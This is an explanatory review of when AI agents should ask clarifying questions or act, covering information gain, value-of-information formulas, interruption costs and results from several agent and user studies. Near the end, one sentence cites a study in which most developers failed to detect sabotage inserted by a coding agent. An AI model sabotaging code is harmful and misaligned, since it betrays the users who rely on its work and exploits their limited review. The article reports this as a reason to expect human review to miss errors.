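After up to nine questions, CLARINET ranked the right book first 17% more often, in relative terms, than systems that chose questions by calculation, including one that used EIG. It did so 39% more often than a model that saw only the conversation. Chi and colleagues point out a weakness that may partly explain why EIG did worse. When a few books have most of the probability, EIG favors questions that separate those few, and successive questions become repetitive. But their version of EIG used a small and fairly weak model to predict the answers, and it did not use the equal weights that worked best with animals.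 The comparison therefore shows only that training can beat a rough calculation of EIG.

### Questions that users struggle to answer

Open questions tend to have higher EIG, because a question with more possible answers can gain more bits. At the extreme, the agent could show the user all its sampled solutions and ask which is right. With the four list-search programs, this would gain two bits, as much as asking about an absent item, but the user would have to read and compare four programs. Kobalczyk and colleagues call such questions unnatural and prefer questions with a few possible answers that divide the solutions evenly.

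Their formula accounts for this by subtracting a penalty from each question's EIG. In their experiments, though, the penalty was the same for every question, so it never affected which question the agent asked. They suggest a larger penalty for questions that are long or need long answers. That seems right, but someone has to decide how many bits a minute of the user's time is worth, and there is no natural way to convert between the two.

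The experiments probably overstate the advantage of open questions. *GuessingGame* (2025) reports that restricting a guessing model to open-ended questions, apart from its final guesses, raised its success rate to 97.4%. CLARINET also learned to ask few yes-or-no questions. But a language model answered CLARINET's questions, and the answers in the programming experiment came from running the correct program. Unlike a person, neither gets tired or has to work out the output of a complicated function by hand. On HumanEval, the advantage of open tests also faded quickly. With EIG and GPT-3.5-turbo, they were ahead by 7.6 points after one question, but yes-or-no tests were marginally ahead after four. On APPS, open tests stayed well ahead.

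Open questions can reveal that the agent's list of programs is incomplete, a benefit that EIG doesn't measure. For example, the user might want the last index when an item occurs twice, which none of the four programs returns. A multiple-choice question built from those programs would push the user towards an option they don't want, unless it included "something else".

#### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

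The calculation for the list-search programs assumes that the user always answers and is always right. Kobalczyk and colleagues make the same assumption, treating mistakes as noise that they chose not to model. In principle, the second form of the EIG formula can account for both missing and wrong answers.

A yes-or-no question that splits the interpretations evenly gains one bit if the user always answers correctly. If the user gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, even an agent that knew what the user meant would be unsure of the reply, with an entropy of 0.47 bits. The gain therefore falls by almost half, to 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

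The best question can change when the user might not know the answer. Asking what the function should do when the item is absent gained two bits, but the user may never have thought about that detail. If there is a 40% chance of "I don't know", whichever program the user wants, the gain falls to 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 bits. Asking about an item that occurs twice gains 1.5 bits if the user can always answer, so it becomes the better question. To adjust for this, the agent must estimate what the user is likely to know. Rao and Daumé's system does this a little, indirectly, because it learned from questions that people had managed to answer.

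If an agent discards every solution that conflicts with a user's reply, a mistaken reply will eliminate the right solution. Later questions can't recover it unless the agent samples again and treats the earlier reply as possibly wrong. It is safer to lower the probability of conflicting solutions than to remove them. If the agent assumes that users are wrong 10% of the time, with errors spread evenly, the reply "None" raises the probability of the matching list-search program to 90% and leaves each of the other three at about 3%.

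Lowering probabilities doesn't completely solve the problem. Chi and colleagues tried updating the probability of each book after every answer, and the right book tended to fall in the ranking as the conversation went on, even though more information should have helped. They observed that one answer that was inaccurate, or that the search system misinterpreted, could shift the probabilities so far that later answers did not correct them. Rewriting the whole conversation as a single new search query after each answer worked much better.

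## Deciding whether to ask or act

To decide whether to ask a clarifying question, the agent has to weigh the benefit of the answer against the burden of asking. Even an informative question may not be worth asking if the agent's best guess is very likely right or a mistake would be easy to fix.

### The break-even rule

Suppose the agent's best guess is right with probability p. A wrong guess leaves the user worse off than a right one by an amount L, and a question costs the user c, in the same units. If the agent acts now, its expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If it asks, and the answer settles the matter, it loses only c. So it should ask when

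(1 − p) × L > c.

Put another way, the agent should act without asking only if its confidence is at least

1 − c/L.

How confident an agent should be before acting without asking depends on how long a wrong guess would take to fix. Suppose a question takes one minute of the user's time. If a wrong guess takes two minutes to fix, the agent should act once it is 50% confident. If a wrong guess takes twenty minutes to fix, the agent should be 95% confident, and if it destroys eight hours of work, 99.8%. If a wrong guess takes less than a minute to fix, the agent should never ask.

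The same arithmetic applies to a model that can decline to answer. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) scores a right answer as 1, a wrong one as −κ, and no answer as 0, so the model needs a confidence of at least κ/(1 + κ) to answer. With κ set to 0.5, a Llama model answered 54% of the questions in one dataset, with 93% accuracy. With κ set to 4, it answered 16%, with 100% accuracy. The method also has a default rule that doesn't use κ, but it made the same choice as the rule with κ set to 1 on at least 98.4% of prompts, so a developer who uses the default is in effect still assuming a penalty for wrong answers.

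The rule also requires p to be the true chance that the guess is right. Suppose c is 2 and L is 30, so the agent needs about 93% confidence to act. An agent that is 95% confident will act, expecting to lose 1.5 on average. If its guesses are right only 80% of the time, it will lose 6 on average.

#### When the answer may not help

Vague and wrong replies, which lower a question's information gain, also change the break-even rule. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, work out the rule for a simulated robot arm that has failed at a task and can either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. If the reply is useless with probability v and wrong with probability w, their rule amounts to asking when

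(1 − v) × (1 − p) × L > c + w × L.

A useless reply gives the robot no new information, which reduces the benefit on the left side, while a wrong reply adds to the cost on the right. In this setup, a wrong repair costs 10 more than a right one, 15% of replies are useless and 5% are wrong. The table shows how confident the robot needs to be before it should act without asking.

| Question cost | If replies are always right | With useless and wrong replies |
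|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 82% |
| 3 | 70% | 59% |
| 6 | 40% | 24% |
| 10 | 0% | Never ask |

Pathak and Krishna then told six openly available models these penalties and let them choose. Three asked every time, whether the penalty for a question was 1 or 10. Llama 3.2 asked in 19% to 29% of cases at every penalty, and no model switched from asking to acting anywhere near the point where acting became the better choice. The models were small, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, and the test had only about 35 cases for each type of failure, but the effect is too large to be due to chance.

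Giving a model the rule didn't fix this, because the model still had to estimate p. One of the six models stated a confidence of 100 every time, so it asked the fewest questions in the cases that called for the most. Pathak and Krishna recommend replacing the model's stated confidence with its measured accuracy on similar past cases, which seems right for any agent whose developer can collect such cases.

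A correct reply does not always solve the problem. *CATWAY* (2026), a method for deciding when a robot should ask about an instruction, adds the expected loss from the robot's next decision to the penalty for asking. A reply clears up an ambiguous instruction, but confirming an unsafe instruction does not make it safe, and the robot may still carry it out.

### The value of information

The break-even rule assumes one best guess, one size of mistake and a question that settles everything. The general version drops these assumptions. Let b(θ) be the probability the agent gives to interpretation θ, and U(θ, a) how good action a would be if the user meant θ. If the agent acts now, it should pick the action with the highest average result, which is worth

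V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a).

After an answer y, the agent has a new belief, b_y, and can pick again. The value of information of a question q is the average result after the answer minus the result of acting now:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) × V(b_y) − V(b).

The agent finds the question q with the largest VoI(q) − c(q), where c(q) is the penalty for asking it. It asks if the difference is positive and acts otherwise. When the answer would fully resolve the ambiguity and all mistakes are equally bad, VoI is (1 − p) × L, which gives the break-even rule again.

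VoI can't be negative if the agent's beliefs are sound and asking doesn't change which actions are available. The agent could always ignore the answer and do what it was going to do, so on average the answer can't hurt. If the agent would do the same thing after every possible answer, VoI is zero, no matter how many bits of information the answer provides.

The expected value of perfect information, which is the value of learning everything relevant, is an upper limit on the VoI of any question. If it's too small to justify even the least burdensome question, the agent can act without drafting any. This limit also helps explain the bar experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues, in which people unsure whether a customer wanted alcohol tended to list the drinks when there were four but ask when there were eight.

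We can see why with some invented numbers. Suppose the right partial list of drinks is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and the bartender thinks both preferences are equally likely, so the entropy is one bit in both bars. In the bar with four drinks, reciting them all takes little effort and is worth 0.9, so perfect information could add only 0.1. In the bar with eight, reciting them all is tedious and worth only 0.4. The bartender who doesn't ask does better to guess, which is worth 0.5, so perfect information could add 0.5.

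The same formula applies to looking things up. Like a question, a search of the company's policies has a cost and some chance of changing the agent's action. Once a question cost 6 or more, reading the robot's own force sensors, at a cost of 0.5, was the best choice for four of the six models that Pathak and Krishna tested.

### The shared folder with numbers

We can use illustrative values to calculate whether an agent should ask or act when told to "delete the old reports". The agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to deleting by date, 0.3 to deleting replaced drafts and 0.2 to deleting reports from closed projects. The right deletion is worth 10, a wrong permanent deletion is worth −20, and asking a question is worth −2.

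If the agent deletes by date, the result is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5

on average. If it asks which of the three the user meant, it will do the right thing and get 10. The VoI is 10 − (−5) = 15, far above the cost of 2, so the agent should ask. If the agent could also leave the folder alone, and that were worth 0, it would prefer that to guessing. The VoI would fall to 10, which is still plenty.

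Now suppose the company keeps deleted files for a month. A wrong guess is a nuisance but ends with the right files deleted, so it is worth 8. Deleting by date is then worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9,

and the VoI is 1. That is less than the question costs, so the agent should go ahead, although it is exactly as unsure as before.

The agent could also ask a narrower question, or one about something else, such as how to report what it did after the deletion. It may not know whether the user would prefer a table or a few sentences. Suppose the user is equally likely to prefer either, and getting the format right is worth 0.2. The table compares five questions the agent could ask.

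| Question | Information gain | VoI, permanent deletion | VoI, files restorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| By date, replaced drafts, or closed projects? | 1.49 bits | 15 | 1 |
| Should I go by date? | 1.00 bit | 9 | 0.6 |
| Only the replaced drafts? | 0.88 bits | 9 | 0.6 |
| Only reports from closed projects? | 0.72 bits | 6 | 0.4 |
| Shall I report back in a table or in sentences? | 1.00 bit | 0.1 | 0.1 |

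The question about the table has as much information gain as asking whether to go by date, and more than asking about closed projects, but its VoI is close to zero. The questions about dates and drafts have the same VoI despite their different information gains, because either one raises the chance of deleting the right files from 50% to 80%.

### Facts that don't change the plan

Real tasks have many unknowns like the format of that message, and agents aren't good at ignoring them. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which a simulated operator knows facts missing from the agent's records. Because these are optimization problems, a program can calculate what each fact is worth.

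The measure differs slightly from VoI because it uses no probabilities. An agent that doesn't know whether a fact holds has to choose one plan for both cases. The value of knowing the fact is the loss in the worse case under the safest such plan, on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1 (the plan can't be carried out). If the same plan is best in both cases, the value is 0.

It can be hard to judge by eye whether a question would help. In one task, a factory blends candy for profit. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but asking about it wouldn't help because the best blend stays the same. The true price of maltose changes the best blend, and asking about it has a value of 0.093.

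Tang and colleagues paired many of the useful facts with a useless lookalike. For example, the best plan depends on whether vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, but not on whether vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the useful facts before submitting a plan, and 32% to 41% of the lookalikes. On 17 of the larger tasks, they showed no real preference for useful facts. GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of about 11 questions on those tasks and uncovered only 37% of the useful facts.

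Most of GPT-6.1 Sol's loss came from not working out which facts it needed, rather than from poor planning. Its average loss over all the tasks was 0.60 when it had to ask for facts, but 0.03 when it received them all at the start.

### Calculating VoI with a language model

Dong and colleagues' algorithm applies the general formula directly, using probabilities from a language model. The model outputs a probability for each interpretation, predicts how a user who meant each one would answer a question, and then outputs updated probabilities for each possible answer. The agent asks only yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions to keep the sums short.

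Dong and colleagues tested it in four domains with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- In an animal guessing game with 100 candidates, a right answer was worth 1.
- In medical diagnosis with 15 candidate diseases, based on real conversations between doctors and patients, a right answer was worth 10.
- In flight booking, the agent saw five of a user's past choices and predicted which of three new flights the user would prefer.
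- In online shopping, the researchers cut details from the request, so that "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "buy a t-shirt".

The researchers compared VoI with four other methods: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to ask, and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. They tried several settings for the fixed number and the threshold and used the best one for the comparison.

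Two conversations, both with a penalty of 0.05 per question, show how the stakes change the agent's behavior. In the animal game, the VoI agent stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, at 55% confidence. An agent waiting for 90% confidence would have asked 17. In the diagnosis, the VoI agent reached 90% confidence in the wrong disease after nine questions. The VoI of another question was still 0.70, so the agent continued to the thirteenth question and changed its answer.

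The alpaca example also shows a limit of the break-even rule. At 55% confidence, with a loss of 1 for being wrong, the expected loss is 0.45, nine times the penalty for asking a question. But no single yes-or-no question would have settled which animal it was, and the best one available would have reduced the expected loss by only about 0.05.

#### Where it won and lost

Dong and colleagues report that VoI matched or beat the best tuned rival in 18 of 20 conditions. Both losses came when the penalty for asking questions was highest. The table shows Gemini's combined scores on the animal and medical tasks, after subtracting that penalty.

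| Cost per question | Best tuned rival | Rival's score | VoI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

An agent that calculated VoI correctly would ask only when the benefit exceeded the cost, so on average it would do no worse than one that never asks. The negative score in the last row therefore suggests that the model overestimated what its questions would achieve. Inaccurate probabilities are a likely cause, since Dong and colleagues found the model's probabilities reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases.

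The results described as "matched" include some in which VoI scored slightly lower. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, asking up to 20 questions every time scored 14.40 on the guessing tasks, while VoI scored 14.14. In online shopping at a cost of 0.05, never asking scored 0.54 and VoI scored 0.52. The exact margins are also uncertain, because the paper's appendix gives Gemini's VoI score at a cost of 0.01 as 7.38, not 8.64.

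Still, the result is useful, because each competing method did well only at some penalties per question. When the penalty rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the score for asking up to 20 questions fell from 14.40 to 6.00 with GPT-4.1. VoI's score fell only to 9.07, which was higher than that of every tuned competing method. A developer who doesn't know the penalty in advance is better off with a method that takes it as an input.

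The researchers say their experiments used predefined sets of actions and questions. They also supplied the cost, which was the same for every question. A deployed agent wouldn't have this help and would have to estimate both c and L.

### When the user can correct a mistake

The methods so far treat acting as the end of the matter. But a user who objects to the result tells the agent as much as an answer to a question would have. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this into a system called REVOIR. In its tests on trivia questions, it works like this:

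1. A language model writes five possible intents and rates how well each fits the conversation. The ratings, scaled to add up to one, become the weights.
2. The model writes five candidate questions and simulates a user's answer to each one under every intent.
3. For each simulated answer, the system updates the weights and estimates how good its next action would be. Averaging these estimates and subtracting the costs gives the value of asking.
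4. It then estimates the value of acting now, including the chance that the user will correct the result.
5. It asks its best question if asking has the higher value, and acts otherwise.

The value of acting is

reward now + P(correction) × (reward after correction − cost of correction),

where REVOIR takes the chance of a correction to be one minus the largest weight.

The restorable folder gives the same result as before. Deleting by date is right half the time, so the expected immediate reward is 0.5 × 10 = 5. The other half of the time, the user has to correct the mistake. If noticing it and restoring the files reduces the reward by 2, the reward after a correction is 10 − 2 = 8. Acting is therefore worth 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 9, and asking is worth 10 − 2 = 8. Acting is worth more because a correction reduces the reward by as much as a question does but is needed only half the time.

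#### Household tasks

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which the user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask for clarification satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. Both used Llama 3.1 70B.

REVOIR needed no training, but in this version its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. Without them, it satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an agent that always asked, and it asked one-eleventh as many questions. So about half of its lead over the trained model came from the examples. The comparison is reasonable because the trained model had also learned from other users.

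#### Ambiguous trivia

The other test used ambiguous trivia questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also built a version of REVOIR that maximizes expected information gain, changing only the reward so that the agent is rewarded for being sure of the user's intent instead of for giving a good answer. With GPT-5.4-mini, this version and a simpler one that asked questions until entropy was low enough needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR for similar accuracy.

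The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, with and without a simulated user who corrects wrong answers. REVOIR and its information-gain version have their largest word budgets here, so each question uses the smallest share of the budget. The prompted agent alternates between written reasoning and actions, and decides when to ask. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Method | Questions, no corrections | Score | Questions, with corrections | Corrections | Score |
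|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 0.553 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.562 |
| Information-gain version | 9.1 | 0.536 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 0.556 |
| Ask until entropy is low | 3.9 | 0.522 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.541 |
| Prompted agent | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.568 |
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |

When the user could correct it, REVOIR asked fewer than half as many questions, as the theory recommends. The differences in accuracy were small. With corrections, the prompted agent scored slightly higher than REVOIR but needed about one more question or correction per conversation. REVOIR also had the model generate roughly four to eight times as much text as the prompted agent did, depending on REVOIR's budget. The reason to use REVOIR on these questions is that it saves the user effort.

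More reasoning did not make the prompted agents better at deciding when to ask. With GPT-5.4-mini, agents set to reason more than a little asked very few questions, and their accuracy improved only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to decide whether they need to ask.

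Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better by answering directly, with some reasoning, than with any of the methods that could ask a question. When someone asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and the television versions. This strategy benefited from scoring that didn't penalize long answers, but it also makes sense in value-of-information terms, because a clarifying question can add little when the answer already covers every reading.

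#### What REVOIR leaves out

REVOIR's main tests used a simulated user instead of real ones, and human reviewers only partly agreed with the simulated user's decisions. REVOIR also can't yet mix questions freely with the steps of a longer task. On the cooking tasks, it asked all its questions before starting.

It also looks only one question ahead, as the algorithm by Dong and colleagues does. Both estimate how well the agent would do if it acted right after the next answer, so they can miss questions that are useful only in combination. For example, in one of the driver-scheduling tasks by Tang and colleagues, an unwritten rule limits each ride to 25 minutes. If the agent has only the records, learning this rule has no value, because the same plan is best with or without it. Once the agent has the other hidden facts, learning the rule has a value of 0.141.

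An agent that recalculates after every answer might discover that the rule matters, but only if another question seemed worth asking first. Looking two questions ahead would catch more of these cases, but it requires many more simulations. With five intents and five candidate questions, REVOIR simulates 25 answers before each decision, and looking a second question ahead would add about 625 more.

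## What a question costs, and what a wrong guess costs

The break-even rule and the value of information are only as reliable as the agent's estimates of what a question and a wrong guess cost.

Pu and colleagues name three drawbacks of asking a question: it interrupts the user's other work, it delays the task until the user replies, and too many questions erode the user's trust. They leave combining the three to future work. Reading the question also takes time, but usually little by comparison. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an average adult reading speed of 238 words a minute, at which a 40-word question takes ten seconds.

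### Interruptions

Getting back to work after a question can take much longer than reading it. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged two weeks of computer activity by 27 people, including developers, managers and researchers. They counted a switch to email or chat within 15 seconds of an alert as an immediate response.

| | Email | Instant messages |
|---|---|---|
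| Alerts that got an immediate response | 41% | 71% |
| Average time before returning to any suspended program | 9.5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Further time to resume the task, after an immediate response | 16.5 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Further time to resume the task, after a delayed response | 16 minutes | 12 minutes |

Alerts don't account for all of this time. People also read other messages and opened other programs, and the study had no comparison group without alerts. The times varied so much that a few very long absences probably raised the averages.

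People who responded later tended to finish a paragraph first, but they didn't resume their work measurably faster. They did return sooner to windows that had stayed mostly visible, so a small question beside the user's work may cause less delay than one that covers it.

Experiments have had mixed results on whether interruptions slow people down. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people answer 12 emails as a human resources manager while a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them with questions roughly every two minutes. Excluding time spent on the interruptions, they finished the emails in 20.3 to 20.6 minutes, compared with 22.8 minutes without interruptions. They wrote slightly shorter emails and made no more errors. But on 20-point scales, their stress rose from 6.9 to more than 9, and their frustration from 4.7 to about 6.5. Questions on the same subject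 as the emails took up as much time as unrelated ones, so an agent's question about the user's current project doesn't necessarily take less of the user's time.

In *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, Conard and Marsh found the opposite effect on speed when 110 students did a jigsaw puzzle. Uninterrupted students were 26% faster than those interrupted once and 30% faster than those interrupted several times. This may be because people can finish an email faster by writing less, but a jigsaw has no such shortcut.

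Claims about how long programmers need to start editing code again after an interruption are more precise than the research behind them. A common figure, which appears in Game Developer's *Programmer, Interrupted*, is 10 to 15 minutes. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analyzed about 10,000 sessions from 85 programmers. Among sessions with any editing, the first edit came within a minute in 10% and after more than half an hour in about 30%. However, they treated any gap of 15 minutes or more as a break, without knowing its cause, and they suspect that debugging caused the longest delays.

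None of these studies measured how much of a user's time an AI agent's question takes. For a user who is watching the agent work, a question may take closer to ten seconds than ten minutes. A user who is busy elsewhere has to stop that work, as they would to answer an instant message, and remember what the agent was doing. Several minutes seems a reasonable guess for that user.

### Delay

If an agent asks a question just after the user goes to bed, work might stop until morning, even if the question takes only seconds to answer. The agent could work on something else in the meantime, but switching tasks can hurt its performance. *Switch-SWE* (2026) tested seven coding agents on tasks that they left unfinished and returned to after working on others. All seven completed fewer of these tasks than when they worked without switching, and at higher cost. An added module raised completion by 5.5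 to 15.5 percentage points for agents switching between tasks in the same code repository, so better software can recover some of the loss.

### Cost formulas and batching

Dong and colleagues use the simplest formula, which gives every question the same cost. Suppose an agent has three questions that would save the user 10, 6 and 4 minutes on average. If asking each one takes 3 minutes of the user's time, all three are worth asking.

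If users lose patience as the questions continue, later questions should count as a greater burden. Suppose the first counts as 3 minutes lost and each later one counts as 2 minutes more than the one before, so that n questions count as 3n + n(n − 1) minutes. The third question now counts as 7 minutes lost and saves only 4, so the agent should stop after two.

A penalty based on length favors questions that are quick to answer. Suppose an open question saves 8 minutes but takes 5 to answer, while a multiple-choice question saves 6 minutes and takes half a minute. The agent would choose the open question if the penalty were constant, but the multiple-choice question if it were based on length, because that question saves a net 5.5 minutes instead of 3. REVOIR's word-based penalty works similarly.

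These formulas leave out an important difference between one message with three questions and three separate messages. If s is the cost of each interruption and t is the time to read and answer each question, then

cost of one message with n questions = s + n × t.

If each message takes a fixed s = 2.5 minutes and each question in it adds t = 0.5 minutes, one question takes 3 minutes. Three questions take 4 minutes in one message and 9 minutes in three separate messages. A question that would save only one minute isn't worth its own message, but it is worth adding to a message the agent is about to send anyway.

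The drawback of batching is that the first answer may make the second question unnecessary. Let r be the probability that the agent will still need the second answer. Asking both questions together adds t to the cost, while waiting adds s + t with probability r. The agent should therefore ask them together when

r > t / (s + t).

The best choice depends on whether the user is present. If the user is away, s also includes the wait for a reply, assumed in the table to be equivalent to 6 minutes of the user's time.

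| User | Interruption and delay (s) | Ask both together if r is above |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the agent | 0.1 minutes | 83% |
| Busy with other work | 2.5 minutes | 17% |
| Away | 8.5 minutes | 6% |

With a constant cost per question, s is zero and batching saves nothing. Developers who use that formula will underestimate the benefit of batching questions for a busy or absent user.

The jigsaw experiment offers some evidence against batching questions, because the difference between one interruption and several wasn't statistically significant. If only the first interruption does much harm, spreading questions out does little extra harm. But the result may not apply to coding, because a programmer may forget a half-formed plan when interrupted a second time, whereas a half-finished jigsaw stays in view.

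### The cost of a wrong guess, in minutes

Suppose an agent analyzes the wrong set of sales figures. The user spends 10 minutes reading the analysis before noticing, 5 minutes breaking off other work to explain the mistake, and 25 minutes held up while the agent starts again. The wrong run costs 40 minutes. If a question costs 3 minutes, the break-even confidence is

1 − 3/40 = 92.5%.

At 90% confidence, guessing would lose an average of 4 minutes, so it is better to ask.

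Now suppose the agent only has to draw a chart, and a wrong one takes 4 minutes to notice, explain and redo. The required confidence falls to 1 − 3/4 = 25%. The agent should draw the chart even if its best guess is probably wrong, because the user can quickly say what they wanted instead.

Computation usually adds little to these figures. If the user's time is worth $60 an hour, $2 of wasted computation adds the equivalent of 2 minutes. Review can add far more, because agents write faster than people read. Long and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents produced about 34 to 47 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, while people read about 5 per second on average. Ten minutes of continuous output would take more than an hour to read.

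Users therefore skim and miss some mistakes. In another study that Long and colleagues cite, 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage inserted by a coding agent. Honest misunderstandings may be easier to spot than sabotage, but the result is a reason not to assume that users will catch every wrong guess.

The table shows how the required confidence changes with these estimates. For the long interruption, the question takes 19 minutes, the sum of the two averages for instant messages with an immediate response. Correcting a wrong result also interrupts the user, so the loss rises by 16 minutes too. In the last row, there is a 30% chance that nobody notices the mistake until others have relied on it, and fixing it then takes 400 minutes.

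| Situation | Question cost | Average loss if wrong | Confidence needed to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong chart | 3 minutes | 4 minutes | 25% |
| Wrong analysis | 3 minutes | 40 minutes | 92.5% |
| Wrong analysis, costly interruption | 19 minutes | 56 minutes | 66% |
| Wrong analysis, sometimes found late | 3 minutes | 148 minutes | 98% |

Irreversible harm is harder to express in minutes. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that an overlong answer wastes time, while breaking down the wrong door may be irreversible, and that the two have no obvious common unit. Even if a user would give three working weeks, or 7,200 minutes, to avoid losing a set of files, the formula would require 99.96% confidence, which probably no agent can distinguish from 99.5%. A fixed rule to get confirmation before irreversible actions seems safer than relying on the calculation.

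### When to act, ask or stay silent

An early version of this calculation appears in Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His program, LookOut, used an email to estimate the probability p that the user wanted help with scheduling. Unlike an agent responding to a request, LookOut could also do nothing, because the user might not want any help.

Each option has one value if the user wants help and another if not, and the program chooses the option with the highest expected value. These values are invented for illustration:

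| Option | User wants the calendar | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Open it | 1 | 0.2 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

Doing nothing is best when p is below 25%, asking is best from 25% to 75%, and opening the calendar is best above 75%. The values also depend on the user's attention. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted calendar might be worth 0 and a question only 0.5. Asking would then never be best, and LookOut should do nothing below about 56% and open the calendar above that. Horvitz adds that doing nothing becomes worse when a user who wants help is in a hurry, which lowers the threshold for acting.

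LookOut also made its questions easy to ignore. If the user didn't respond, the question disappeared after a delay that depended on how likely the user was to want help. If the program couldn't identify the exact time of a meeting, it could open the calendar to the right week instead of guessing an hour. Users could set the values or the thresholds themselves.

Horvitz also recorded how long several users spent on a message before opening the scheduling service. They waited longer with longer messages, up to a limit, and LookOut delayed its offers accordingly. The paper doesn't test whether LookOut saved users time overall. Silence is rarely a good option for an agent with an explicit request because it leaves the work undone, but the lower threshold still applies to help that nobody requested.

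### Do people ask in proportion to what they could lose?

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether people's questions follow expected regret, which is another name for the expected value of perfect information.

In the bartender experiment, 125 people each read four short scenarios and chose among four replies. They could list every option, list only the options of one kind or the other, or ask a clarifying question. The researchers varied the number of options and whether the customer's preference was almost certain or completely open.

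As described earlier, people who were unsure tended to ask when there were many options. Expected regret predicts this, because it equals the cost of listing everything or the chance of a wrong guess, whichever is smaller. The researchers' model turns this into a probability of asking:

P(ask) = 1 / (1 + e^(−3.6 × (expected regret − 0.18))).

The numbers 3.6 and 0.18 are averages that they estimated from the responses. Putting the other average estimates into the formula gives these approximate predictions:

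| Scenario | Chance of a wrong guess | Cost of listing everything | Expected regret | Predicted asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few options, preference almost certain | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 44% |
| Few options, preference open | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 44% |
| Many options, preference almost certain | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 49% |
| Many options, preference open | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 62% |

The model predicted responses significantly better than versions that left out either uncertainty or the cost of listing. It didn't explain why people who guessed tended to choose whichever kind of option the story mentioned last.

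The kitchen cabinet experiment fits the theory less well. A third cabinet raises the expected regret by a third, but it hardly changed the rating for asking. More serious mistakes raised that rating by only about 4.5 points out of 100. Uncertainty should also matter more when mistakes are serious, but a second possible meaning raised the rating by 21 points when mistakes were serious and 19 when they were minor. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that people first decide whether they know enough to act, and only then compare the possible actions.

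That seems plausible, but it makes people a doubtful model for agents, because an agent that copied these ratings would respond too little to the size of the possible loss. The experiments also didn't vary what makes asking difficult, such as time pressure or the embarrassment of questioning a superior.

### How users respond to questions

People seem to like a few good questions. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Half got an answer immediately, and the other half first answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences. Those who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, although their general trust in the assistant didn't change.

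They also checked the answers less carefully. Each person saw three answers, two of which broke a requirement stated in the scenario, such as having the lock installed within a week. People who had answered questions spent less time reviewing, made fewer follow-up requests, and more often accepted answers unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were most likely to miss an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered. For example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted professional installation, follow the reply, and still recommend an installer who couldn't come in time.

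This suggests that asking about one detail may make errors in other details harder to catch, a drawback that none of the formulas includes. The size of this effect is uncertain because the questions also led to more personalized answers, and people may have accepted those partly because they liked them. An agent that asks a question can reduce the risk by then showing how its result meets the user's stated requirements.

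Research on search engines suggests that users have a similar tolerance for questions. Zheng and colleagues cite studies in which well-designed questions helped people say what they wanted to compare, improved their searches and made them more satisfied, while poor questions hindered their searches. Another study they cite found that questions can increase users' trust and confidence but also demand more mental effort.

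None of this shows how many questions users will accept. Zheng and colleagues selected their questions for quality, always asked two, and gave each only two possible answers. Their participants were also paid, so they had less reason to give up than someone waiting for a hotel booking.

### Several agents, and private details

The largest gap in the evidence is about people who run several agents at once. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who do this regularly, most often three sessions at a time. The developers sometimes missed that an agent was waiting for input, or lost track of which session was doing what. One who ran five or six said he was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or redirecting it.

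Suppose each agent asks the user a question every 20 minutes, and each question takes 3 minutes of the user's time. Three agents would take up 27 minutes of every hour. Eight would need 72 minutes an hour, so unanswered questions would pile up. Each question would then also delay the other agents, which an agent considering only its own task would miss.

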